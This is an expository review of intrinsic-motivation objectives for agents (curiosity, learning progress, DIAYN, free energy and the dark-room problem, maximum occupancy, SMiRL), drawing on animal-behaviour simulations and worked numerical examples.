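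Oudeyer and colleagues prevent this by giving each region its own model, so learning in one region doesn't affect the others. Schillaci and colleagues give their robot an episodic memory of past experiences for the same purpose.

### Zebrafish that give up and try again

Keller and colleagues compared several of these drives with real animals. They chose a behaviour in which young zebrafish give up swimming. Experimenters hold a fish's head still and show it a moving pattern, as if a current were carrying it backwards. The fish swims, but this doesn't affect the pattern. After a while it stops, and later it tries again. Earlier recordings had shown that certain neurons signal the failed attempts, and that support cells called astrocytes add up these signals until swimming stops.

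The simulated fish had a camera and five motorised joints. It had no task, but it paid a penalty for moving. The researchers tested four existing drives:

- The Intrinsic Curiosity Module rewards surprise, measured on features that help to identify the agent's own actions.
- Random Network Distillation rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, which tend to be large for unfamiliar sights.
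- Disagreement rewards situations in which several forward models make different predictions.
- γ-progress rewards improvement, as described above.

None of them reproduced the cycle. The agents changed strategy for a while and then settled into either constant swimming or constant rest. Keller and colleagues explain that these rewards fade when any strategy is repeated. The penalty for moving remains, which probably explains why some agents ended up at rest.

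Their own drive, 3M-Progress, also compares two models, but the older one is frozen. It learned in an environment where swimming moves the fish, while the current model learns in the experiment, where swimming achieves nothing. When the agent swims, the two models make different predictions, and when it rests they mostly agree. The reward is the gap between the present mismatch, $\epsilon_t$, and its running average, $\hat{\epsilon}_t$:

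$$r_t = |\hat{\epsilon}_t - \epsilon_t|$$

The agent gets more reward by resting after a long swim, when the average is high, and by swimming after a long rest, when it is low. Because the frozen model is not updated on the new situation, the mismatch persists and continues to produce reward.

Within 10 million steps, this agent was switching between swimming and rest much as the fish do. The researchers then paired each recorded neuron and astrocyte with the most similar unit in the agent's network. The 3M-Progress agent accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in the recordings, far more than agents with the other drives did.

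The study is strong evidence that the four older drives are poor models of this behaviour. It is weaker evidence for 3M-Progress as a general drive, because Keller and colleagues designed in much of the alternation. They rewarded the agent for departing from the average in either direction so that it would keep returning to both behaviours, and they used a separate reward to make sure that the frozen model had experienced both swimming and rest. Despite its name, the drive no longer measures progress, since the agent can keep earning the reward without improving its predictions.

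The match with the brain recordings is more independent evidence, because the agent never trained on them. However, the comparison covers only the periods around a switch, when all the fish's brains respond in almost the same way, and an agent that rarely switches is bound to do badly on it.

### Twenty drives in a fruit fly

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, of 20 drives in a simulated fruit fly. Ten times a second, the fly chose one of seven ready-made behaviours: walking forward, turning gently or sharply to either side, stopping and grooming. The agents trained in arenas with obstacles and smells. Each then spent nine 30-minute sessions in darkness, fixed in place above a ball, to match recordings from nine real flies.

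Nine of the 20 drives produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction. The γ-progress agent turned both ways, so Kutscher and colleagues could apply a harder test to it. In real flies, activity in one part of the brain gives some indication of whether the fly will turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. The researchers measured how well they could predict turns from this activity, and from the fly's movement over the same period, and did the same for the agents. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

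| | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

The γ-progress agent's movement predicted its turns with 72.4% accuracy, but its internal activity predicted them less well than the flies' did. Its behaviour was regular, but it lacked the internal signs of a coming turn that the flies show. Never Give Up, which rewards novelty, came close to the flies on internal activity, but its movement was slightly more informative than its internal activity, whereas in flies internal activity was the more informative of the two. Only DIAYN exceeded the flies on both measures and kept the same ratio between them.

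DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", gives the agent a skill number, $z$, at the start of each episode. A second network tries to guess the number from what the agent senses, and the reward is

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct number and $p$ is the probability of getting it by chance. With 50 skills, as in this study, the reward is zero if the network can only guess and about 5.6 bits if it is certain. Unlike learning progress, it stays high once the agent has learned its skills.

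DIAYN added a lasting tendency to favour certain turns, because the agent kept one skill for a whole test session and different skills favoured different turns. Real flies also differ widely. One made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, and another made 27 left and 543 right. The nine DIAYN sessions covered more of this range than the sessions of any other drive. An untrained network with the same skill numbers showed much less variety, so the numbers alone don't explain DIAYN's variety. But some of the variation among the flies may come from slight differences in how the experimenters mounted them on the ball, which a model of fly behaviour need not reproduce.

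DIAYN also has a degenerate solution. Belikov imagines an agent that starts at the centre of a disc and gives each skill a different direction. The network can then identify every skill even if the agent never goes far from the centre.

The fly study is less informative about whether learning progress runs out. Kutscher and colleagues trained each drive only once, and the γ-progress model received just 245 updates, so it had little time to make progress, let alone run out of it. They also left out 3M-Progress, so their study doesn't directly compare the best drives from the two studies.

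## The dark-room argument and the replies from active inference

If an objective makes a robot sit still, its designer can choose another one. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, can change his objective less freely, because his free energy principle is a theory of what living things already do. It holds that organisms stay alive by keeping their surprise low. For example, a fish on a riverbank is in a surprising state because it senses things that living fish rarely sense, and it will soon die unless it gets back into the water.

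An organism can't easily calculate its own surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Free energy is a substitute that it can calculate. Let $o$ be an observation, $h$ its hidden cause and $q(h)$ the organism's current belief about that cause. Then

$$F = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(h)\,\|\,p(h)\big) - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(o \mid h)] = -\ln p(o) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(h)\,\|\,p(h \mid o)\big)$$

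The first version uses only things the organism has, namely its belief and its model of the world. In the second version, free energy is the surprise plus a penalty for being wrong about the cause, so it can never be lower than the surprise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. In its model, the chance of a predator is 10%, and the chance of a rustle is 90% with a predator and 10% without one. If the animal doesn't change its mind, its free energy is 2.08 nats. If it correctly raises the chance of a predator to 50%, its free energy falls to 1.71 nats. This equals the surprise of the rustle, so no further change in belief can lower it. The surprise of silence is only 0.20 nats, so the animal could lower its free energy further by going somewhere quiet.

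Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) write in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that Friston added this use of action to older theories of perception. Models in which an agent both perceives and acts by minimising free energy are called active inference models. Predictive processing is a wider family of theories in which the brain works by reducing prediction error.

### The argument

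The objection has a simple structure:

1. Organisms act only to minimise surprise.
2. Nothing is less surprising than a dark, silent room.
3. Organisms should therefore find such a room and stay there.
4. They don't.

The dark-room argument is about as old as the theory's account of action. *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* quotes a passage in which friends and colleagues who hear the theory invariably reply that they should just close their eyes or head for a dark room.

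The argument is valid, so a defender of the theory has to reject one of the first two premises. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) describes theories that reject the first by adding a separate reward-seeking mechanism. This readily explains why the animal leaves the room, but it gives up the theory's main attraction, its use of a single principle to explain perception and action. Friston rejects the second premise instead.

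### A dark room can be surprising

The 2012 paper is a conversation between Friston, the information theorist Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark. Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model. The readings in a dark room have low entropy, $H(s)$, but an organism minimises its average surprise under its own model $m$, which he writes $H(s \mid m)$. A creature that expects a varied world will therefore find the dark room surprising and leave. He compares it to someone who turns up for a football match and finds the ground empty.

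In an invented example, a creature can have ten different readings, and its model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of the other nine a probability of 0.11. In a dark room its surprise is 4.6 nats at every step, although the readings never change. In a meadow that produces the other nine readings at random, its surprise is 2.2 nats. To minimise surprise, it should leave for the meadow. A cave animal with the opposite expectations should stay in the dark, and Friston points out that such animals exist.

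Friston's reply works only if evidence doesn't overturn the creature's expectations. Suppose the creature learns by counting, and starts with expectations equivalent to 100 past readings, 1 of them dark and 11 of each of nine other kinds. After ten more dark readings, it expects darkness as much as any other kind of reading, and any further dark readings make the dark room the least surprising place it knows.

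Friston attributes these expectations to evolution, and counts the creature's body as part of its model. Sims gives the example of cyanobacteria, which photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen by night. Their internal clock keeps running without light, which only adjusts its timing. If the clock embodies an expectation of daylight, a spell in the dark doesn't erase that expectation. Sims argues that a representation of the body in the brain would not be enough, because the brain should revise it like any other belief.

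Most of the robots and simulated agents in earlier sections had no such expectations. The camera agent that learned to stand still had a forward model trained only on its own experience, and nothing in it made stillness surprising. So Friston's reply may defend a theory about animals, but it doesn't solve the problem for an agent whose expectations are all learned.

### Can the expectations explain anything at all?

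Thornton thought the reply had a serious drawback. If an agent's model records only how often each reading occurs, the theory predicts that the agent will hide in a dark room. Allowing the agent to have any model avoids this prediction, but then the theory seems to be true by definition.

He illustrated this with four camera robots at a football match, each of which sees a pink blob in the corner of its image. All four minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. One tries to sharpen the edge of the blob and crashes into a barrier. For another, blobs are unsurprising, so it does nothing. A third seeks more texture and ends up in a back room in front of a tartan flag. The last recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

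The charge is correct as a piece of mathematics. Take any reward $r(x)$ for an outcome $x$, and give the agent the expectation

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{Z}, \qquad -\ln p(x) = -r(x) + \ln Z$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $\ln Z$ is a constant, the least surprising outcome is now the one with the highest reward. An agent that "expects" to be rich behaves like one that wants money. Unless something restricts the expectations, minimising surprise can therefore fit any behaviour that maximising a reward can fit.

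Friston answers that natural selection restricts them. In a given environment, one of Thornton's robots will have the lowest average free energy, and evolution, or a sensible designer, would keep that one. Clark was not satisfied, because a wood contains many species, each adapted in its own way, and he couldn't see how the principle would pick out the best one.

Using average surprise to choose the model creates a further problem. If selection can also change the model, the penalty for the model's mistakes can fall to zero, leaving only $H(s)$, the quantity that favours dark rooms. Friston agrees that one could rank woodland creatures by the entropy of what they sense over time, though he says that those which keep it low only briefly would rank worse. But of two animals that live equally long, one in a well-stocked burrow would still rank above one that roams. To explain why any animal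 evolved to expect variety, one has to consider where its food, mates and predators are, and those facts then provide most of the explanation.

Friston says that the tautology is deliberate, and compares it to fitness in evolutionary theory, where the fit are those that survive. Sims defends the comparison by noting that natural selection also sounds true by definition, yet almost everyone accepts that it describes a real causal process. On this view, a very general principle may still be useful if it leads to specific, testable models. This is a reasonable defence, but biologists can measure a bird's beak without first knowing whether the bird survived. Friston's theory needs a similar way to measure expectations without inferring them from the behaviour they are meant to explain.

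Sims takes an example from Gershman and Daw in which a woman who has been poor all her life is offered a winning lottery ticket. Being rich would be a very unusual state for her, so it seems she should refuse. Sims replies that the woman has a deeper expectation of being fed, which the money would help to fulfil. She would no doubt take the ticket, but her long experience of poverty would also have explained a refusal.

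### Predictions that make themselves true

In 2020 the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. They first dismiss the obvious reply that a person in a dark room would get hungry and leave. Following the philosopher Colin Klein, they argue that hunger in a dark room is very easy to predict, since it gets worse until you die. The theory still has to explain why a predictable feeling would make anyone get up.

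Friston would explain eating by saying that people predict they will eat, and then act to make the prediction true. Sun and Firestone reply that there are always two ways to remove a mismatch between a prediction and what happens. A thirsty person can drink, or can stop predicting a drink, and the second is often easier. Making the prediction impossible to revise doesn't seem to help, because people go without water when it is unsafe, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike.

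Sun and Firestone compare the theory to behaviourism. B. F. Skinner tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, and when people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, he said they were reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing. They think the same of "we leave dark rooms because we predict that we won't stay in them". In the same way, one could explain dancing by a prediction that we won't stand still.

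Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that some predictions have to be optimistic. An animal in a famine must keep predicting normal blood sugar, because if it expected starvation it would have no reason to look for food. Whether the animal acts on the world or revises its prediction depends on precision, the confidence that the brain attaches to a prediction. A hunger striker doesn't eat because a political expectation has temporarily gained more precision than the bodily one. A child who thinks she is very good at maths, then finds that she isn't, may lower her expectations instead.

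They also make the charge of circularity against explanations that appeal to desires. They argue that saying people give to charity because they want to be charitable explains very little, whereas their theory can at least describe how someone acquires and loses a goal. They insist that the theory is testable because, once researchers have specified an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything the organism does must follow from reducing long-term prediction error.

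Their most useful evidence comes from placebos. When experimenters change how confident people are that a treatment will relieve their pain, the amount of relief changes too. The theory needs independent ways like this to manipulate expectations, but evidence about pain relief is still far from showing that the theory explains charity.

Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, replaces the dark room with a "Homeostatic Room", which has a thermostat, a drip with the right balance of electrolytes and whatever else the body needs. All the bodily predictions come true there, yet most people would still want to leave. In a roughly similar experiment, rats prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food, according to *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026). A defender of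 the theory can add that people also expect to see friends and go on hikes. But Sun and Firestone object that a prediction only counts as optimistic if it matches what the person wants, so the theory again relies on the desires it was meant to do without.

They also ask about pessimistic predictions. Someone who predicts drinking too much on a night out may bring less cash or ask friends to keep watch. If predictions drive people to fulfil them, this one should make the person drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues could reply that the prediction has too little precision to drive action, but that again requires a way to measure precision in advance.

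Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, raises a separate problem about speed. If the brain passes on only its prediction errors, a very simple error signal takes many rounds of guessing to correct a bad guess, and an animal with a lion approaching can't wait that long. If the signal is rich enough to identify an unexpected elephant at the front door, the brain could have just passed on that information directly. Klein accepts that error signals work well in some parts of the brain, such as motor control, but doubts that they can do everything.

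### What a planner will pay for information

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, give a reply that relies less on fixed expectations. An agent that plans ahead may leave a dark room and accept more surprise now, because what it learns will help it avoid surprise later. Such an agent chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(h \mid o)\,\|\,q(h)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}[\ln p(o)]$$

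The first term is minus the expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects the next observation to change its beliefs. The second is minus the expected log preference, where $p(o)$ is high for observations the agent expects, or prefers, to have.

A T-shaped maze shows how the two terms compete. Food is in the left or the right arm with equal probability, and a cue at the foot of the maze shows which arm. Looking at the cue would take an agent at the start from 50/50 to certainty, a gain of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, while staying put would teach it nothing.

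Suppose the agent plans only one step and ignores the food. If its log preference for the quiet start exceeds its log preference for seeing the cue by 0.5 nats, it will go and look, because the expected information gain of 0.69 nats is larger, but if the difference is 1 nat, it will stay. An agent can therefore still choose the dark room if it prefers the dark strongly enough, which here means expecting the start more than twice as much as either reading of the cue.

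The information term does handle noise well. A cue that is right 90% of the time provides about 0.37 nats of information, and one that is right half the time provides none. An agent that knows a television shows only noise therefore has no reason to watch it, although an agent that is still unsure may watch for a while.

Once the agent has seen the cue, the information gain is zero and only its preferences determine what it does. It walks to the correct arm if it prefers food, or goes back to the quiet start and stays there if it prefers that. As under learning progress, curiosity eventually stops driving the agent, and then only a preference for being somewhere else keeps it out of the dark. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) says that expected free energy elegantly solves the dark-room problem, but its explanation is the same as Friston's original reply,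 that humans don't expect to spend long in dark rooms.

It is also not obvious that the information term belongs in a theory of minimising surprise. An agent that looks two steps ahead already has a reason to visit the cue. If food is worth 3 nats more than the start and the cue 1 nat less, going to the cue and then to the food gains 2 nats over staying put, without any bonus for information. The bonus makes a difference mainly when the information has no further use, as with the agent that ignored the food. This may describe curiosity well, but such an agent accepts extra surprise that is never offset by lower surprise later.

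Seth and colleagues argue that the term arises from the mathematics of planning over a sequence of future observations, so it isn't an ad hoc addition. They add that the formula has several versions, and that researchers can test which one best predicts behaviour such as eye movements. This reply answers the charge of emptiness better than an appeal to optimism does, because the formula specifies how much an agent should give up for a given piece of information.

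Sun and Firestone reply that nobody has said whether the agent looks ahead a day or a lifetime, and a theory with such a flexible horizon can fit almost any result. They give more weight to the many things people do that have little to do with improving their predictions. People replay a favourite song, which teaches them very little, and a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip. Seth and colleagues had conceded that their approach might not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They called the free energy principle a framework for generating hypotheses rather than a hypothesis. I think this concession settles much of the dispute, because it is compatible with the framework but not with the claim that one principle explains everything people do.

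### Control without an accurate picture

Manuel Baltieri and Christopher Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, argue that the puzzle comes from a mistaken picture of perception and control, in which an agent should carry an accurate model of the world. If accuracy is the aim, a dark room is ideal, because no world is easier to model.

Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, describe a simulated light-seeking agent that behaves adaptively even though its simple model bears little resemblance to its surroundings. In their view, a model should be a compact description of how sensing and acting go together, and its purpose is to produce useful action.

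A thermostat set to 20 degrees can be said to "predict" 20 degrees. In a cellar that is always at 8 degrees, an accurate predictor would soon learn to expect 8 and have no error left to correct. The thermostat's prediction is fixed, so its error stays at 12 degrees for as long as it is there, and it keeps the heating on. It never faces a dark-room problem because it isn't required to predict the cellar's temperature accurately.

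This diagnosis seems correct, and it explains why the two sides so often misunderstand each other. Critics imagine a predictor that learns what the world is like, whereas the expectations in many models of active inference are more like a thermostat's setting. A thermostat's setting comes from its owner, and an animal's expectations presumably come from evolution. Baltieri and Buckley remove the paradox but don't explain where the expectations come from. Their account also makes it harder to deny Sun and Firestone's point that "prediction" has become another word for a goal.

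### Rewarding varied paths

The maximum occupancy principle drops predictability altogether. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act to keep as many different futures as possible in use. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha\,H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\,H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

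The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two. The discount $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later steps count for less.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, an agent with five equally good moves earns $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats, per step by choosing at random. An agent that always stays still earns nothing, so doing nothing is no longer optimal. A dead agent can't choose and so also earns nothing, which gives a living agent a reason to eat even though food carries no reward.

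This produces purposeful behaviour when energy is short. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\gamma V}$, where $V$ is the value of the state it leads to. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, one move leads to food and a future worth 16 nats, and the other four lead to death, worth 0. The probability that the agent doesn't choose food is then about two in a million. Once it has eaten, it goes back to wandering.

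The principle prevents stillness more effectively than it prevents staying in dull places. In a dark room where all five moves are still possible, the agent earns the same 1.6 nats per step by wandering about, so it has no reason to leave until it needs food.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the maximum-occupancy principle in a grid of four rooms, each with a small food source in one corner. Agents had nine actions and lost one unit of energy per step. In 50,000 steps, the maximum-occupancy agent entered all four rooms. A second agent was rewarded for food, with enough random actions added to make it survive equally long, and it spent most of its time near one food source. A third agent moved purely at random and starved before it had explored much of the grid.

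They then made one room noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring square whatever it did. With $\beta$ above zero, the agent values unpredictable results, which can lead to the noisy-TV problem. At $\beta = 0.3$, the noisy room could attract or repel the agent, depending on how much weight it gave the future.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues' review, published in January 2026, treats the rival theories as variations on the same formula. It also names a paradox for most of them:

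| Objective | Weight on unpredictable results ($\beta$) | Where the agent gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum occupancy | 1, or 0 in some versions | A "grand roulette" with endless possible bets |
| Information gain | Large, with beliefs as the states | A noisy television |
| Free energy | Large, plus a reward for matching a target distribution | A dark room with food, water and shelter |
| Empowerment (approximately) | Negative | None given |

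The grand roulette is a fair counterpart to the dark room, because a gambler who can place countless different bets has an enormous variety of paths to follow without leaving the table. The review's dark room is essentially Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room, and the agent gets stuck there only if its target distribution covers nothing beyond bodily needs.

The review also shows a simulated four-legged "ant" that, driven by path variety, discovered how to walk, turn, rotate and jump. An ant rewarded for its speed to the right ended up just running to the right. The contrast is clear, although a reward for doing one thing could hardly have produced anything else.

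### The objectives side by side

*Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (2023) compares the three objectives in simulations of a pole balanced on a cart and a grid world, where agents could observe everything. The empowerment and free-energy agents kept to a fairly small set of states and actions, and the empowerment agent favoured unstable balance points. The maximum-occupancy agent explored the grid and made the cart and pole "dance". The paper also reports a proof that some recent versions of the free-energy agent always take the single best action in each state, except where actions tie.

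Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, made the test harder by hiding information. Their world is a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Either source may be empty, and an agent can tell only by standing on it. From any other square, its observation of that source is equally likely to be right or wrong. Every step uses a unit of energy, and an agent that runs out can never move again. The active-inference agent had equal preferences for all combinations of position and energy, except for a strong preference against having no energy.

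The maximum-occupancy agent travelled between the two sources, and switched between exploring and looking for food according to its energy and beliefs. The active-inference and empowerment agents each spent most of their time around a single source.

Part of the reason is that the active-inference agent's objective penalises uninformative readings. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote write its expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity, where ambiguity is the average surprise left in a reading when the agent knows the true state. On a food source, one reading is certain and the other is a coin toss, so the ambiguity is 0.69 nats. On any other square both are coin tosses, and the ambiguity is 1.39 nats. The shortest route between the sources crosses seven such squares, which adds about 4.9 nats before discounting, compared with staying on a source. If the agent could see food from a distance, this penalty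 would disappear and the agent might well travel more.

Equal preferences for all squares also don't make the agent visit them all. When it knows exactly where a move will take it, every square adds the same amount to its risk, so it gains nothing by moving. To make it roam, a designer would have to give it different preferences or add randomness to its choices, and the study includes a setting for adding randomness.

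Moreno-Bote is a co-author of the original proposal, the review and the 2026 comparison. The comparison judges agents partly by how rich and widespread their behaviour is, which gives an obvious advantage to an agent rewarded for variety. The result shows that expected free energy with nearly neutral preferences can keep an agent close to one food source. It does not show that animals follow the maximum occupancy principle instead, since an animal that has found a reliable source of food may well stay near it.

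## Surprise minimisation in unstable environments

Most of the remedies so far change the agent's objective or give it expectations that experience can't overturn. Another approach is to leave the objective alone and put the agent in a world that keeps changing on its own. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2021) did this in *SMiRL*, with a method they had first posted in 2019. The name is short for surprise minimising reinforcement learning, and they took the idea from Friston's free energy principle. They consider the usual test worlds unrealistically static, because hardly anything changes unless the agent changes it. In nature, weather and other animals bring plenty of novelty to an agent that does nothing, and the hard part is keeping things steady.

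They therefore chose unstable environments, which become more disordered unless the agent acts to prevent it. An agent that does nothing there is soon surprised.

### One density per lifetime

A SMiRL agent doesn't predict the next state from the last one. It keeps a density, a probability distribution over the states it has visited in the current episode, and any state that is rare in this record counts as surprising. Each episode runs as follows:

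1. The history starts with only the first state.
2. The program fits a density $p_\theta$ to the history, where $\theta$ stands for the density's parameters, such as averages.
3. The policy, which is the network that chooses actions, picks one using the present state $s_t$, the parameters $\theta_t$ and the step number $t$.
4. The agent reaches a new state and receives the reward $r_t = \log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1})$, which is minus its surprise.
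5. The program adds the new state to the history and returns to step 2.

At the end of each episode, the program discards the history, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. The density is therefore estimated from a single episode, which Berseth and colleagues treat as a lifetime, while the policy improves over many episodes.

This version of Tetris has a board 4 squares wide and 10 high. The density records how often each of the 40 squares has been full so far. Suppose every square has been in its usual state, full or empty, on 90% of the boards. A new board with every square in its usual state then has a surprise of about 6.1 bits, and each square that differs adds another 3.2 bits.

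The agent can keep its average surprise low only by preventing the states from varying much. SMiRL therefore starts from the kind of objective under which the agent always chose the dark room in the three-room example.

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, illustrate the difference with two states, A and B. An agent that almost always alternates between them is nearly perfectly predictable from one step to the next, but it spends about half its time in each, so under SMiRL it would have about 1 bit of surprise per step. Their method subtracts the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next state given the earlier ones, from a task reward. The penalty for a regular routine is then almost zero, but the agent depends on the task reward for a reason to move.

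### Why the policy has to see the density

Suppose an agent can be in a hut or a meadow. In one episode it has spent nine of its ten steps in the hut, so another step there brings 0.15 bits of surprise and a step in the meadow brings 3.32. In another episode it has spent nine of its ten steps in the meadow, and the figures are reversed. If the policy's only input were the agent's position, the same step would earn different rewards in the two episodes with nothing in the input to account for the difference, and no fixed rule for choosing between hut and meadow would suit both.

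Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. Adding $\theta_t$ to the policy's input makes this true again. The step number matters because it determines how quickly the density will change. If the agent has spent half of its steps in the hut, one more step there raises the share to 54.5% after 10 steps, but only to 50.5% after 90.

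*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) later applied the same fix to novelty rewards, which also shift as the agent gains experience. On the largest version of DeepSea, a hard exploration task, its best agent averaged 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the best agent trained with a method that uses separate policies for exploration and the task. That method did better on one of the smaller versions. These agents were rewarded for seeking surprise, so the results support showing the density to the policy whether the reward encourages surprise or discourages it.

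A policy that receives the density can also learn to change it. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) describes two ways to raise the reward. The agent can go to states that are already familiar, or it can change the density by going to an unfamiliar state and staying there until it becomes familiar.

### When a shelter is worth the search

An agent might accept more surprise now to reduce its total, as an invented example shows. An episode lasts 100 steps, and the weather outside is so changeable that each step there brings 2 bits of surprise. An agent that stays outside accumulates 200 bits. Another agent spends 10 steps searching for a shelter, at 4 bits a step because everything on the way is new, and then sits inside for 90 steps at 0.1 bits a step. Its total is 40 + 9 = 49 bits.

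Whether searching for shelter reduces total surprise depends on the length of the episode and the weather. Over 20 steps, the agent accumulates 40 bits of surprise if it stays outside and 41 if it searches, so searching is better only in episodes of at least 21 steps. Over 100 steps, staying outside is better if each step there adds less than 0.49 bits. On a calm day, when each step adds 0.1 bits, the agent accumulates only 10 bits by staying put, so the same objective gives it no reason to move.

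Berseth and colleagues created a similar situation in a simulated haunted house. Enemies pursue the agent, which can see only its immediate surroundings. Doors in random places lead to a safe room that the enemies can't enter. A successful agent encounters more surprise early in the episode, while it looks for the doors, and much less later.

However, the agent found the safe room only when the researchers added an exploration bonus based on how rarely it had visited each state. The sum of 49 bits explains why the shelter is worth finding, but an agent that has never been inside has no experience of those quiet steps. Until it gets there by chance or through some other drive, its own reward discourages it from searching.

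### Tetris, Doom and a falling humanoid

The final version of *SMiRL* (2019) averages the game results over six training runs with different random seeds and the humanoid results over twelve. The main comparisons are with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and Random Network Distillation, the two surprise-seeking drives from the zebrafish study. The game experiments also include an agent trained on the real score, to show what is achievable.

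In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent learned to clear rows, stopped losing, and played about as well as the agent trained on the score. Each new piece makes the board fuller and less like the earlier boards, so clearing rows is the only way to keep it familiar. The novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores fell as training continued.

In the first Doom scenario, enemies throw fireballs and the player can only step left or right. The agent learned to dodge almost as well as one trained to avoid damage. Its density covered a coarse 10 × 13 pixel image, in which an exploding fireball changes a large part of the view. Novelty-seeking agents again got worse with training. In the other scenario, enemies also advance and the player can shoot them. There, Berseth and colleagues added the surprise reward to a reward for staying alive, and the agent learned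 substantially faster than with the survival reward alone or with a novelty bonus.

The humanoid was a simulated two-legged figure that moved in a vertical plane. At the cliff, it started at the edge in a random pose, moving forwards at 1 metre per second, and learned to brace itself against the ground. On a treadmill running backwards at the same speed, it hopped forwards to stay on longer, but had trouble learning to walk properly without an added curiosity reward. On a narrow pedestal, it learned to keep its balance while the program pushed it at random and threw boxes at it. With the Intrinsic Curiosity Module alone, the humanoid jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, since there are many ways to fall.

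The same objective produced all these behaviours, which are far more varied than keeping a distance from a wall. But in Tetris, the researchers had to manually remove an incentive to lose early. The reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero and extra steps can't raise the total. An agent that loses after 10 steps at 6 bits each ends with 60 bits of surprise, while one that plays well for 100 steps at 3 bits each ends with 300.

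Agents ended their Tetris and Doom episodes early, so Berseth and colleagues changed both games. In Tetris they used "soft resets", which empty a full board without ending the episode or erasing its history. In Doom they used "god mode", which prevents the player from dying. Quitting is another degenerate solution, and it is more attractive in an unstable world because leaving a chaotic world avoids more surprise than leaving a calm one.

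### Testing whether a world is unstable

A designer needs to know in advance whether an environment is unstable enough to suit surprise minimisation. *SMiRL* offers a test that compares the entropy of the states reached by three agents: one that minimises surprise, one that seeks novelty, and one that acts at random, which serves as the baseline. If the surprise-minimising agent's entropy is far below the baseline and the novelty-seeking agent's is barely above it, the environment already supplies about as much novelty as an agent could find.

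A negative score on the test means there is more room to lower the entropy than to raise it, and a positive score means the reverse. Tetris scores −10.4, so the test predicts that minimising surprise will produce useful behaviour there. Berzerk, an Atari game in which the player fights robots in a maze, scores +14.3, which predicts that seeking novelty will work better. Doom also has enemies, so enemies alone evidently don't make a world unstable in the relevant sense. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later used the difference from a random agent's entropy as a training signal.

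The test has a weakness, because a random agent creates some of the disorder itself. In a static room with five squares, an agent that wanders at random visits them about equally, which gives an entropy of about 2.3 bits. A novelty seeker can't raise that figure, and an agent that stands still lowers it to zero. Because entropy can only fall from the random agent's level, the room looks unstable even though nothing in it moves except the agent. Adding an agent that does nothing to the comparison would reveal the mistake, since its entropy would also be zero. The problem doesn't arise in Tetris, where every step drops a piece and no agent can stand still.

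### A remedy that depends on the world

Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that SMiRL uses disruptive forces to avoid degenerate solutions, such as staying in a single state, and that without them inaction would be enough to minimise surprise. The objective still gives the highest reward for an unchanging state, and the designer relies on the environment to make that state unavailable.

In a static world, the dark-room solution therefore returns. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026), SMiRL almost never reached the exit of a static maze across 15 seeds.

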